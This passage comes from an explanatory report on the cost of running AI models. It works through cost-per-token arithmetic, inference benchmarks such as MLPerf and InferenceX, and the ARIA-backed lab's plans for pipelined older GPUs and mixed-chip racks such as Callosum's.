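The hourly equipment cost is the purchase price divided by the number of hours the owner expects to keep the rack in service. Power usage effectiveness accounts for the building's energy overhead, such as cooling. The examples below count only the tokens the rack generates, not those in prompts.

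### A worked example

These figures are illustrative and do not describe a real product. A commercial rack costs £3 million and stays in service for four years, or 35,040 hours, so the equipment costs about £86 an hour. The rack draws 120 kW in a building with a PUE of 1.2, and electricity costs 20p per kilowatt-hour, which makes

120 × 1.2 × £0.20 = £29 an hour.

The total is just over £114, since both figures are rounded up. The rack produces 300,000 tokens a second across all its users, or 1.08 billion an hour. Each million tokens therefore costs about 11p.

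If a new design did the same work with 90 per cent less power, the saving Lumai claims for its optical technology, the electricity bill would fall from £29 to £3 an hour. The equipment would still cost £86 an hour, so the cost per token would fall by only about 23 per cent. Even free electricity would cut it by only about a quarter. Doubling the output would halve the cost per token, because it would spread both costs over twice as many tokens.

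| Illustrative rack | Equipment per hour | Electricity per hour | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial rack | £86 | £29 | 300,000 | 10.6p |
| Same rack, 90% less power | £86 | £3 | 300,000 | 8.2p |
| Same rack, twice the output | £86 | £29 | 600,000 | 5.3p |
| Half the price and power, 40% of the output | £43 | £14 | 120,000 | 13.2p |

The maker of the last rack could truthfully advertise that it costs half as much as the commercial one and uses half the power, but its tokens cost 25 per cent more.

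The purchase price of a prototype is the hardest figure to fill in. A rack built by hand may cost several times as much as the same design would in mass production. Using the actual cost could therefore make a good technology look uncompetitive, but the result of using a forecast would depend on the maker's optimism. CommonAI could avoid the problem by measuring output and power and then calculating the highest price at which the new rack would match the commercial one. For the last rack in the table, that price is about £1.1 million. A buyer can then judge whether the maker is likely to get the price down to that level.

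The formula also leaves out rent, staff, repairs and interest. If the owner borrowed the £3 million at 10 per cent a year and repaid it steadily over the four years, interest would add about £17 an hour, or 15 per cent. These costs matter most when they differ between the two racks, for example if the new one needed an engineer on call.

### Throughput, response time and utilisation

The figure of 300,000 tokens a second is the rack's throughput, its total output for all users. It is a poor guide to how long each user waits, which depends on the delay before the first token and the speed at which the rest follow. Larger batches usually slow each user's answer but raise throughput, so the rack's cost per token varies with batch size.

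The research firm SemiAnalysis, which publishes its benchmark logs, compared NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, with B200 GPUs in ordinary servers of eight in *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026). When each user received 60 tokens a second, a GPU in the rack produced nearly three times as many tokens as one in a server. At 130 tokens a second per user, the advantage had almost disappeared and the rack cost more per token. At that speed the system can serve only a few users at once, so the work fits on eight GPUs and the fast connections among all 72 help little.

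At still higher speeds, the choice of commercial baseline could decide whether a new rack looks cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* estimates that running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese model, at 200 tokens a second per user costs $1.41 per million tokens on NVIDIA's B300 and $5.92 on its GB200 rack. AMD's MI355X could not reach that speed. An experimental rack that did the same for $3 would be about half as expensive as the GB200 rack but twice as expensive as the B300. A fair baseline is therefore the cheapest commercial system that can run the same model at the same speed, which may not be the newest or the largest.

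The delay before the first token needs its own limit. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, found that some systems had high throughput and produced answers at a good pace once they started, but took far too long to start. In most services that run AI agents (programs that work through a task in many steps), they expect 90 per cent of requests to start within 0.2 to 5 seconds, depending on the application. A company that processes documents overnight can accept a much longer delay in exchange for cheaper tokens.

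Utilisation is the share of a rack's possible output that customers actually use. The 11p in the example assumes 100 per cent utilisation, day and night. At 40 per cent, the equipment costs the same but produces fewer tokens, so the cost rises to between 22p and 27p per million tokens, depending on how far power use falls when the rack is less busy. Breakdowns every few days also raise the cost per token, even if the rack is very fast between them.

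The lab cannot measure a future customer's utilisation, but it can measure cost at several loads and record how often the rack is unavailable. These results have to come from the same runs. Otherwise a maker could quote a rack's throughput with thousands of users and its response time with only one.

### How a component's gain disappears

Suppose a system takes 20 milliseconds to produce each user's next token: 12 reading memory, 5 exchanging results between chips and 3 running other software. Memory that works twice as fast saves 6 milliseconds, which raises output by 43 per cent rather than doubling it. If the new memory also makes the whole rack 40 per cent more expensive, the cost per token in the worked example falls by 9 per cent. Even infinitely fast memory would leave 8 milliseconds of other work, limiting output to two and a half times its original level.

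Sometimes the gain disappears altogether. Patel and colleagues found that several ways of speeding up inference worked well separately on AMD's chips but gave disappointing results together. One of them, called disaggregation, runs prefill on one group of chips and decode on another, so that long prompts do not interrupt answers already in progress. According to calculations, this should easily beat a single server of MI355X chips, but it was slower when users needed fast answers because AMD's software was not ready for the combination.

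NVIDIA had a similar difficulty with its racks. In tests of the MiniMax M3 model, Quilici and colleagues found that ordinary eight-GPU servers produced more tokens per dollar than the racks. One reason was the router, the program that sends each request to a suitable group of chips. Its work grows with the number and length of conversations in progress, and it could become too slow to keep the chips busy.

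Both companies have large software teams and sell these products to demanding customers, so a start-up connecting its first chip to a complete rack will probably run into more problems of this kind. But a disappointing first result may be temporary. AMD's software improvements nearly doubled the output of its chips on one model in under two months, on the same hardware. If CommonAI retested each rack some months after the first attempt, it could see which problems were due to unfinished software.

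### MLPerf Inference

The lab can use an existing set of public tests called MLPerf Inference. MLCommons, an industry consortium with more than 125 member organisations, runs the tests and fixes the model, the data and the minimum accuracy for each one. Hardware companies and their customers run the tests on their own systems and submit the results.

A test described by MLCommons (2026) runs GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on the system being tested. The system must first reach a required accuracy on hard questions in mathematics, science and programming, such as 82.92 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems. This prevents a company from gaining speed by simplifying the model until its answers get worse. The system then summarises medical articles, reading about 5,000 tokens and producing about 1,250 for each. MLCommons also checks that the average summary is within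 10 per cent of the expected length, since a system could otherwise finish early by writing less.

The response-time limits depend on the scenario:

- **Server:** 99 per cent of answers must start within 3 seconds, and each later token may take up to 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 tokens a second.
- **Interactive:** 99 per cent must start within 2 seconds, and each later token may take up to 15 milliseconds, or about 67 tokens a second.

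MLPerf also has an offline scenario without such limits. In the April 2026 round, NVIDIA reported 2.49 million tokens a second offline for another model, DeepSeek-R1, and 251,000 in the interactive scenario. Part of this tenfold difference may come from differences in system size, because NVIDIA drew its results from several entries.

The latest MLPerf Inference round, version 6.1, came out on 16 September 2026 with results from a record 30 organisations. According to Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), it added a test in which several models work together to search a collection of documents and write an answer. MLCommons' announcement of the results contained no prices, costs or energy figures, so a buyer has to find most of the figures for the cost formula elsewhere. Submitters also tune their software for the benchmark, so an ordinary customer may not get the same speed.

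The lack of energy figures can make new hardware look more efficient than it is. Rißka reports in *MLPerf Inference v6.1* that NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin system was up to 2.5 or 3.7 times as fast as its predecessor, depending on the test. But each new chip can draw 2,300 watts, compared with 1,400 for the old one. If both drew their maximum power, the new system was at most about 1.5 or 2.3 times as fast per watt.

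Companies also choose which tests to enter. taekim, in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, noted that Google had left its current AI chip out of the April round. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* adds that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel used different models, scenarios and system sizes in that round, so their results were only partly comparable. A product missing from the table is not necessarily slow, and the leader may have had few competitors in that test.

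MLCommons has begun to deal with some of these weaknesses in a newer benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints. Testers connect to a running service over a network, much as a customer would, and measure it with different numbers of simultaneous users (MLCommons, 2026). The results appear as a curve of total throughput against each user's speed. The curve moves in steps between measured points because a smooth line could suggest speeds the system never reached. Companies can submit results at any time, subject to review, instead of waiting for a round every six months.

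The first full results came out on 16 November. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, claimed more than ten times the previous generation's throughput per watt for AI agents. The September figures implied a gain of only 1.5 to 2.3 times. The two sets of tests used different workloads, and NVIDIA had two more months to improve its software. The company may also have chosen the speed per user at which its new system did best. A single multiple is therefore almost useless as a target for the lab to beat unless the workload and speed per user are also given.

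### InferenceX, formerly InferenceMAX

SemiAnalysis runs a benchmark called InferenceX, originally InferenceMAX. The third version, which came out in August 2026, runs continuously on more than 1,000 chips that together draw about two megawatts. Unlike MLPerf Inference, it includes costs, which SemiAnalysis calculates by dividing its estimate of what each system costs to own and operate by the throughput it measures. The accuracy of these costs therefore depends on the firm's estimates of equipment prices, electricity and other expenses.

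The main change in the new version is the workload. Older tests typically gave a model 8,000 tokens to read and asked for 1,000 in return, starting from scratch each time. The new AgentX test replays 393 recorded sessions of SemiAnalysis staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Quilici and colleagues report that a typical request in the tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. Most of the input was earlier conversation that the system had already processed.

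A system that still has the earlier results in its key-value cache can skip nearly all of that work, while one that has lost them has to start again. The amount of memory, and how quickly the software finds the right part of it, can therefore matter more than the speed of the arithmetic. A new accelerator with little memory might do very well on the older test and badly on this one, but it could still be a good product for short questions. CommonAI should therefore base the workload on a real use and publish the lengths of the prompts and answers.

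The InferenceX sessions come from one company's staff, and a bank's customer-service system would produce very different traffic. The August version covers only NVIDIA and AMD chips. Both companies helped SemiAnalysis with hardware or software, although the benchmark's logs are public. Like MLPerf, InferenceX cannot test closed models such as Claude on hardware that outsiders control.

Some buyers will never own a rack and will instead pay an online service for tokens. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compares such services by speed, price, quality and estimated energy, and by combined measures such as energy used per correct answer. Two companies with identical racks can offer quite different value, because one may run a simplified version of a model or keep its customers in a queue. The lab could usefully measure cost per completed task as well as cost per token, particularly if a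 new chip calculates less precisely and tasks have to be repeated more often.

### What the lab has published

By December 2026, ARIA and CommonAI had apparently not published a benchmark result for any of the four clusters or named a commercial baseline, a model, a workload or a limit on response time. ARIA says only that for each rack "we should be able to compare the full systems-level performance" with that of commercial products.

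This is not a sign that the racks have failed, since the lab opened in February and its engineers may still be getting the first systems to work. But CommonAI could publish the rules of the comparison before a rack is finished. Fixing them before it sees the results would avoid suspicion that it chose the model or speed that made a partner's hardware look best.

The comparison could build on existing benchmarks. MLPerf Inference has a category for research, development and internal systems, so entrants need not sell their hardware. MLPerf Endpoints needs only a service that testers can reach over a network, which the vLLM software that CommonAI is adapting can provide. InferenceX already uses vLLM on commercial GPUs, and anyone can copy its settings.

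An early prototype may have room for only a small model. Running the same model on a 72-GPU commercial rack would leave most of that rack's memory and connections largely unused, which would make the prototype look better than it is. A single server, or even a single GPU, might be the right baseline at first. The lab could move to larger models and systems as the prototype grew.

### What a thousandfold reduction would mean

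The cost target has been described in different ways. When Scaling Compute began in 2024, its question was whether new hardware could reduce "the cost of running large-scale AI by more than 1,000 times", according to ARIA. The agency has also described the target as cutting the cost of AI hardware, and CommonAI reported that in February Suraj Bramhavar spoke of reducing "compute costs by 1000x". None of these statements specifies the system, year or workload to use as the baseline. The natural assumption is a commercial system from 2024.

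The differences in wording matter because the price of the rack is only part of the cost of a token. If the price of the £3 million rack fell a thousandfold, to £3,000, the owner would still pay £29 an hour for electricity, so the cost per million tokens would fall only about fourfold, from 10.6p to about 2.7p. A thousandfold fall in the total cost per token would require far more tokens from each pound spent on equipment and each unit of electricity.

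Commercial systems are also becoming cheaper to run. If their cost per token fell threefold every year, it would be a thousandth of the original after

log 1,000 ÷ log 3 = 6.3 years.

Starting from 2024, the market would get there in about 2030 without any help from the lab.

Recent measurements suggest that threefold is a reasonable but rough assumption. Rißka reports that results in the September round of MLPerf Inference were about 5.7 times as high as a year earlier. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take four years. But this is a gain in speed, and some of it came from larger systems and chips that use more power, so costs must have fallen more slowly. Quilici and colleagues found that on a model called Qwen3.5, NVIDIA's B300 did 12 times as much work per dollar as the H100, which came out about three years earlier. That is equivalent to costs falling 2.3-fold a year, and at that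 rate the market would need just over eight years for a thousandfold gain. The comparison excludes software improvements that benefited both chips, so costs probably fell faster overall.

These figures estimate what it costs to produce a token. The price a customer pays also depends on competition, profit margins and how much money the seller is willing to lose to gain customers, so it can fall without any technical progress. The bill for a task can also rise while the price of a token falls, because newer models often produce many more tokens before they answer. The lab should compare its costs with other costs, not with prices, or it may credit its hardware with a saving that came from a price war.

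The reason the market's costs fall also matters. If researchers develop a smaller model that performs just as well, it will usually be cheaper to run on the experimental rack too, so the ratio between the two racks' costs may hardly change. A better NVIDIA chip, or software that works only on NVIDIA's chips, lowers only the baseline's cost and can therefore eliminate a start-up's advantage. If such improvements cut costs threefold a year, a technology ten times cheaper than today's best would be only 1.1 times cheaper after two years of development.

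Reaching the target early would still be valuable. If the lab's hardware achieved the full thousandfold reduction in 2028, and commercial costs had fallen threefold a year since 2024, the new hardware would cost about a twelfth as much as its competitors. In 2030 it would cost about the same as them. ARIA almost certainly did not mean that the hardware should be a thousand times cheaper than the commercial systems of 2030, because that would require a total reduction of about a millionfold.

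By the start of 2025 ARIA was describing its goals as "moving targets", and it introduced continuous benchmarking to compare new technologies with what the market offers at the time. This works well for judging individual racks, but it leaves the meaning of the thousandfold figure unclear. ARIA could report two ratios for each technology, one against a fixed system from 2024 to measure progress towards the target, and one against the best current system to show whether anyone had a reason to buy.

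The current baseline would need frequent updates. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* estimates that running one DeepSeek model on the B300 now costs 56 per cent less than it did on 2 October, and that running it on AMD's MI355X costs 40 per cent less than it did on 12 October. An experimental rack that cost half as much to run as the B300 did on 2 October would therefore be more expensive than the B300 is now. In the six months CommonAI has to build a rack, commercial costs could easily fall by more than the saving it hopes to find.

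CommonAI could keep up with new commercial systems by renting one for a few days instead of buying each one. It could run the lab's own workload on the rented system, with the latest software, in the same week as the final test of the experimental rack.

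## Running models on older and mixed chips

Two of the lab's four clusters are meant to make tokens cheaper without a new chip design. Cluster 1, with Quettaflop AI, runs models on older, cheaper GPUs. Cluster 2, with Callosum, combines different kinds of accelerators and gives each the work that suits it. On ARIA's page about the lab, Suraj Bramhavar argues that most of the industry pursues top performance by integrating proprietary and largely identical hardware ever more tightly. He expects costs to fall much faster with low-power chips, new networks and software, and open interfaces.

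### How pipeline parallelism works

Cluster 1 relies on pipeline parallelism, which lets several small chips share a model that is too big for any one of them. A language model consists of layers of weights, and a typical model with 70 billion weights has about 80 layers. Every token passes through the layers in a fixed order. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, which becomes the next layer's input.

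The earlier example stored each weight in one byte. Developers often release models with 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, and then 70 billion weights need 140 GB. Many older gaming and workstation cards have 24 GB of memory. Eight of them have 192 GB, so the model fits with 52 GB to spare for the key-value (KV) cache and the software. The cards then work like this:

1. The software puts layers 1 to 10 on the first card, layers 11 to 20 on the second, and so on. Each card is one stage of the pipeline.
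2. A batch of requests enters the first card, which runs its ten layers and sends the results to the second card.
3. While the second card works on that batch, the first card starts on another.
4. The eighth card produces the next token for every request in the batch. Those tokens go back to the first card and the batch starts another round.

Each card keeps the part of the KV cache that belongs to its own layers, so the cache never has to move.

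The cards are idle while the pipeline fills and empties. With p stages, the first batch takes p steps to come out, and each later batch comes out one step after the one before it. If there are m batches, the whole job takes m + p − 1 steps, and each card works for m of them. The idle fraction is therefore

(p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1).

With eight stages, the cards are idle 47 per cent of the time when there are eight batches and 11 per cent when there are 56.

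The formula assumes that the pipeline starts and ends empty, but a busy service receives new requests all the time. All eight cards can stay busy while the service generates answers if at least eight batches are in circulation. With one user there is only one batch, so seven cards are always waiting. SemiAnalysis' *Pipeline parallelism* also notes that only a stream of simultaneous work keeps the stages full. The formula also assumes that every batch takes equally long, but a batch with a long new prompt can delay all the batches behind it, so the software has to cut long prompts into pieces.

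### Why slow connections are enough

The main alternative is tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across all the cards. Each card multiplies the input by its share of the layer's weights, and the cards then add their partial results together before any can continue. This usually happens twice per layer, so a model with 80 layers needs 160 exchanges among all the cards for every token. A pipeline of eight cards needs only seven hand-offs between cards per token.

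If a model passes 8,192 two-byte numbers per token between its layers, a 1,000-token prompt requires each hand-off in a pipeline to carry about 16 MB. Over an ordinary network connection of 10 gigabits a second, the seven hand-offs take 0.09 seconds in total. With tensor parallelism, each card sends about 4.6 GB in total, which takes 3.7 seconds over the same connection. The fastest links inside a modern AI server can send that much in about a hundredth of a second, but they are a large part of why such servers are expensive.

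Tensor parallelism can slow down even on good hardware. *SiPipe* (2025), a paper on pipelined inference, reports that the exchanges between GPUs become a bottleneck beyond four to eight GPUs. The Kempner Institute's *Deployment and Inference*, a handbook for users of Harvard's AI computers, advises keeping a job's GPUs on as few servers as possible because connections between servers are much slower than those inside them. Prime Intellect, a company that wants to run inference on computers scattered across the internet, considers pipelining the best method for this because the stages exchange so little data.

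Pipelining also allows more flexibility in the number of chips. The cloud company Hyperstack's *Deploy Qwen3.8 Max on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.4T Inference* (2026) describes a model whose weights take up 2.5 terabytes. Tensor parallelism has to divide the model's 64 attention heads (the units that compare each token with earlier ones) evenly among the GPUs, so six or seven servers cannot run the model that way, even though they have enough memory for it. A pipeline can give some cards more layers than others. A model of this size would still need at least 105 cards of 24 GB for its weights alone.

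Large services can combine the two methods, using tensor parallelism inside each server and a pipeline between servers. LMSYS's *Pipeline Parallelism in SGLang* (2026) tested this with SGLang, an open-source program for running models. SGLang split long prompts into pieces of about 12,000 tokens, which moved through the pipeline one after another, so even a single long prompt could keep several stages busy. Four stages of eight GPUs processed prompts for the DeepSeek-V3.1 model 3.31 times as fast as one group of eight. Because this took four times as many GPUs, each GPU did about 83 per cent as much work as in the single group.

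That is a good result, but it covers only prefill, and the GPUs were NVIDIA H20s, a data-centre product with fast links inside each server. The result is weaker evidence for decode, the slow part of most chatbot requests, and for cheap cards with ordinary connections.

### What pipelining cannot fix

Each token still has to pass through all eight cards in turn. Suppose each card reads 0.9 trillion bytes a second, roughly the speed of a high-end gaming card from 2020. A card then takes about 20 milliseconds to read its 17.5 GB of weights and the users' stored results, so each token takes about 160 milliseconds and each user receives about six tokens a second. That is roughly reading speed, which is enough for a simple chatbot but very slow for a programming agent. Adding more cards of the same type would not help, because each card would hold fewer layers but the token would pass through more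 cards. With tensor parallelism, all eight cards read their shares at the same time, so the reading takes only 20 milliseconds per token, but slow connections between the cards can cancel much of the gain.

The 160 milliseconds is twice the limit in the server scenario of the MLPerf test described earlier. That test uses a different model, a mixture-of-experts model that activates only some of its weights for each token. Slow memory limits such models less, because a card has less to read. Qwen3.8 Max, the 2.5-terabyte model, uses 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion weights for each token. But when many users share a batch, their tokens use different weights, so this advantage shrinks.

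A pipeline uses its spare memory inefficiently too. If the model's cache takes about 0.33 MB per token, 52 GB has room for 128 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, with about 10 GB left over. The software has to divide these conversations into eight groups of 16 to keep all the cards busy. All 128 caches take up memory, but each time a card reads its weights, it serves only 16 conversations. The total output is 16 tokens every 20 milliseconds, or 800 a second.

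Two newer accelerators with 80 GB each can run the same model with tensor parallelism over a fast link. If each reads 3.5 trillion bytes a second, as in the first chatbot example, the pair can serve 48 such users at once and produce about 2,150 tokens a second. The prices below are assumptions, and each includes a share of a server. The electricity figures count only the cards, with the 20 per cent building overhead and four-year life used in earlier examples.

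| Illustrative system | Price | Power | Tokens per second | Speed per user | Cost per million tokens at 20p per kWh | Cost per million tokens at 5p per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight older cards, pipelined | £8,000 | 2.8 kW | 800 | 6 | 31.3p | 13.8p |
| Two newer accelerators | £50,000 | 1.4 kW | 2,150 | 45 | 22.8p | 19.5p |

The older cards use more than five times as much electricity per token as the newer ones. At the low American electricity price, they are still the better buy if slow answers are acceptable. At the British price, they would be the more expensive choice even if they were free, because their electricity alone costs 23.3p per million tokens. Limiting each card to 250 watts would reduce the total cost to 24.6p if it didn't slow the cards down, which is plausible because they spend most of their time waiting for memory. An operator might also want old cards because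 new ones are hard to get.

The case for Cluster 1 therefore depends heavily on power, and the table leaves out the fans and processors in old servers, which would add to the electricity bill.

### What Quettaflop AI has to show

The vLLM software that CommonAI is adapting already has a setting for pipeline parallelism, as the Kempner Institute handbook shows. Quettaflop's contribution is presumably to make the method work better on cheap cards, perhaps through better scheduling or less traffic between them. CommonAI could measure that contribution by also running ordinary vLLM on the same cards.

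ARIA names Quettaflop as the technology partner for Cluster 1, but little else about it is public. There appears to be no published description of its product, no announced funding and no published measurements.

The company was not on ARIA's first list of partners. That list included Sequrity.AI, which was to help with the commercial comparisons, but ARIA's current page does not mention it. ARIA may have stopped listing partners without their own cluster, but it is unclear who now checks that the commercial baseline is fair.

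### Dividing a request between unlike chips

Cluster 2 is designed around the different needs of prefill, which requires fast arithmetic, and decode, which requires fast memory. A chip that does both very well is expensive, and half of what the owner paid for is idle at any moment. An operator can instead buy some chips for prefill and others for decode, and use a program called a scheduler to send each phase to the right chips.

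Two hypothetical chips cost the same. One, the compute chip, performs 2,000 trillion operations a second and reads 2 trillion bytes a second from memory. The other, the memory chip, performs 500 trillion operations a second and reads 8 trillion bytes. Both run a model with 70 billion one-byte weights. Each prompt has 8,000 tokens and each answer has 500. During decode, when the model generates the answer, a chip serves 16 users at once.

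Prefill takes 1,120 trillion operations per request. Each decode step reads 70 GB of weights and 42 GB of cache, and produces one token for each of the 16 users. Dividing the decode time among those users gives the chip time that each request needs:

| Chip | Prefill | Decode | Total per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute chip only | 0.56 s | 1.75 s | 2.31 s |
| Memory chip only | 2.24 s | 0.44 s | 2.68 s |
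| Compute chip for prefill, memory chip for decode | 0.56 s | 0.44 s | 1.00 s |

A hundred compute chips could serve 43 requests a second, and a hundred memory chips could serve 37. For the same money, a mix of 56 compute chips and 44 memory chips could serve 100 requests a second.

The gain depends on the mix of chips matching the work, because the scheduler can move work between chips within seconds but cannot change the chips themselves. Suppose users start asking for answers of only 50 tokens, perhaps because they want documents classified instead of summarised. The 56 compute chips can still handle only 100 prompts a second, while the memory chips are almost idle. A hundred compute chips would now serve 136 requests a second. Even if the scheduler gave the memory chips some of the prefill, the mix would reach only about 117.

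The scheduler also has to choose chips for each request without knowing how long the answer will be. A sensible approach is to estimate the length from similar requests, pick the prefill chip with the shortest queue, and then look for a decode chip with enough free memory for the conversation. If the estimate is far off, processed prompts pile up waiting for a decode chip.

### Moving the key-value cache

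When prefill and decode run on separate chips, the prefill chip has to send the KV cache to the decode chip, a step that a single chip avoids. For an 8,000-token prompt in this model, the cache is 2.6 GB. A connection of 400 gigabits a second moves it in about 0.05 seconds, compared with 0.56 seconds for prefill. A 10-gigabit connection takes 2.1 seconds, nearly four times as long as the prefill. A network that is fast enough for Cluster 1 could therefore be too slow for Cluster 2.

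Software can hide part of the delay. The prefill chip finishes the cache one layer at a time, so it can send the first layer's results while it calculates the second layer's. The decode chip then receives most of the cache before prefill ends. This shortens each user's wait, but the same amount of data still crosses the network. At 100 requests a second, the example produces about 260 GB of cache traffic a second.

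Programming agents make the choice harder. The typical AgentX request has 88,000 tokens of input, which would need 29 GB of cache in this model, although some newer models compress their caches. But the decode chip may already hold most of that cache from earlier in the conversation. If the user adds only a few hundred tokens, sending everything back to a prefill chip would be wasteful, so the decode chip should probably process the new text itself, even though it is slower at the arithmetic.

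### Supporting several chip makers

Chips from different makers often arrange the same data differently. One may store the cache in 16-bit numbers and another in 8-bit numbers, or they may divide it into blocks of different sizes. Someone has to write software to convert the data and check that rounding does not make the model's answers worse. A model also needs efficient routines for each kind of chip, and a new model may need new routines for all of them.

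*Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (2026) shows some of the work involved. Its researchers first connected the two makers' GPUs by copying data through each server's CPUs. This worked, but the frequent copying kept the GPUs from running at full speed. They then developed a way to send data directly from one maker's GPU to the other's. The experiments involved training models of about 7 and 8 billion weights, so they do not measure the speed of a mixed inference service, but moving a KV cache between makers' chips raises the same data-transfer problem.

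The number of combinations grows quickly as kinds of chip are added. With seven kinds, there are 42 ways to run prefill on one and decode on another, and each new version of a maker's software may break some of them. The AMD case in the previous section, where separating prefill and decode made a system slower, involved only one maker's chips.

### What Callosum has built

Callosum sells software that tackles this problem for its customers. Danyal Akarca and Jascha Achterberg, who met as PhD students at Cambridge, founded the London company on an analogy with the brain, which combines many specialised kinds of cell instead of copying one. The analogy is not evidence that a mixed rack is cheaper.

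Callosum's first product is a cloud service called Tailored Inference. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI workload optimization startup Callosum raises $100M* (2026), it breaks a task into steps, sends each step to the AI model best equipped for it, and runs that model on the chip that suits it. Easy steps go to cheap models and hard ones to the most capable. The service supports accelerators from more than half a dozen companies.

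One of them is Cerebras, an American company that makes each of its chips from a whole silicon wafer. Cerebras recommends its latest system, the CS-4, especially for decode, and suggests pairing it with chips from companies such as AMD or Amazon Web Services (AWS) for prefill. Callosum can run work on both companies' chips, so it already has the components needed for the kind of split in the example above.

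Investors have put more than $110 million into Callosum. The venture fund Plural led the first round, which raised $10.25 million in February 2026. ARIA gave Callosum a research grant at about the same time but did not invest, Akarca told Kahn (2026), in *Startup aiming to break Nvidia's strangehold on AI data center workloads*. The second round, in August, raised $100 million and was one of the largest seed rounds in Europe, according to AlbionVC's *Callosum raises $100m seed round to build the Intelligent Systems layer*. Atomico led it, and the British government's Sovereign AI fund took part. Neither the size of the government's investment nor its share of the company is public, according to The Next Web's *Callosum raises $100m to make AI workloads cheaper*.

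Callosum's performance figures come from the company and its investors:

- **February:** On complex tasks such as operating a computer, the system was twice as accurate, seven times as fast and four times cheaper than the same work on identical hardware, as Kahn reports.
- **August:** On tasks in financial services, it ran four times as fast, cut computing costs by 70 per cent and improved success rates by 10 per cent. The comparison was with a single leading model on conventional GPUs, according to AlbionVC.
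- **August:** Some tasks finished 3.7 times as fast as with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the output was better, as SiliconANGLE reports.

The August comparisons change the model as well as the chips, so they do not show how much of the gain came from mixed hardware. Much of it could come from using cheaper models. If one model costs a tenth as much to run as another, moving 78 per cent of the work to it cuts the bill by 70 per cent on the same chips. The February comparison may have the same problem, because Achterberg attributed the better accuracy to using more than one model.

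CommonAI can run four tests to separate the effect of using several models from the effect of mixing chips. It would run the same tasks with one model and with several, each on uniform GPUs and on mixed chips. If running several models costs nearly the same on both kinds of hardware, Callosum would still have a useful product, but its customers would not need mixed chips to benefit.

In a talk reported by AI Engineer (2026), Callosum engineer Adrian Bertagnoli pointed to specialisation inside models, between cooperating agents, and between prefill and decode. According to that report, these changes "do not yet require an entirely heterogeneous cluster". An operator can separate prefill from decode with two groups of the same GPU.

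Callosum's role in the lab extends beyond its own cluster. AlbionVC calls it a founding member and says it is integrating technology from Oriole Networks and Lumai, the partners for Clusters 3 and 4, into large AI systems. This could give those companies useful software. But if a rack combined their new hardware with Callosum's scheduler, it would contain more than one unproven technology, and a poor result would be harder to explain.

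### What research on mixed hardware has found

Most published comparisons of mixed and uniform systems rest on calculations. *Efficient and Scalable Agentic AI with Heterogeneous Systems* (2025) modelled the cost of running Llama 3 models with prefill on one kind of chip and decode on another. The researchers assumed that each request had 4,096 input tokens and 512 output tokens, and that the buyer paid for the equipment over four years at 8 per cent interest. They calibrated their performance model with hardware measurements and compared six pairs of chips with a baseline that used NVIDIA's H100 for both phases.

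Pairing NVIDIA's B200 for prefill with Intel's Gaudi 3 for decode gave the best value overall. But the B200 is a generation newer than the H100, so part of the advantage may come from replacing an old chip with a new one. For a buyer today, the relevant comparison is between that pair and the B200 doing both jobs.

The work can also be divided within each layer of a model, between the attention part, which reads the KV cache, and the feed-forward part, which does most of the multiplication by fixed weights. *AFD-Ledger* (2026) examined systems that put these two parts on different chips, and used an analytical model to reconstruct an earlier comparison. In that reconstruction, 33 H20 GPUs produced 66,100 tokens a second, while a mixed system with 20 H20s for attention and 24 L40S GPUs for the feed-forward part produced 96,700.

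That is 46 per cent more output, but from 44 GPUs instead of 33, so output per GPU rose by only about 10 per cent. Since the two types of GPU differ in price and power, neither figure shows which system is cheaper. The researchers also found that the ratio changed when both designs could use any of five types of GPU. A mixed system that outperforms a uniform system of H20s may therefore not outperform the best uniform system a buyer could assemble.

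*Beyond Prefill-Decode Disaggregation* (2026) proposes dividing the work even more finely, by scheduling a model's individual operations across different chips while it runs. Finer splits give the scheduler more chances to match each operation to a suitable chip, but data then moves between chips more often, so the connections between them matter more.

A buyer can check such calculations only roughly against published measurements. *Agentic AI for Heterogeneous System Design Across Chip, Scale-Up, and Scale-Out Domains* (2026) used an AI agent to search for good mixed designs and a performance model to score them. The researchers checked the model in 32 ways. In one check it predicted 109 tokens a second per user, while published measurements of comparable systems ranged from about 60 to 150. The prediction is therefore realistic, but the range is too wide to confirm a gain of 10 or even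 50 per cent. This is a strong reason to build Cluster 2 and measure it.

Measurements of the individual chips are becoming available. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares accelerators from Cerebras, SambaNova, Groq, Intel and Google with GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD. It covers delay, throughput, power and energy efficiency on complete workloads and smaller tests. A scheduler needs such data to decide where to send work. It also needs to account for the overhead of moving data between each pair of chips, which tests of one platform at a time cannot measure.

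ARIA originally promised that Callosum would "establish a new inference scaling law" in the lab. A scaling law is a formula that predicts how performance grows as a system gets larger, so establishing one requires measurements at several sizes. *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (2026) offers a theory of what such a law might look like. It predicts that mixed hardware does better when resources are limited, and that the advantage disappears as they become unlimited. Its curve for the general case is a sketch, not a simulation result.

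If the theory is right, a single rack could make mixed hardware look better than it would in a large data centre. But with only two prefill chips and two decode chips, a brief run of long prompts can leave half the rack idle, whereas a service with thousands of each can average out such swings. CommonAI could test which effect is larger by running the same work on a quarter, half and all of the rack.

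### The case for uniform racks

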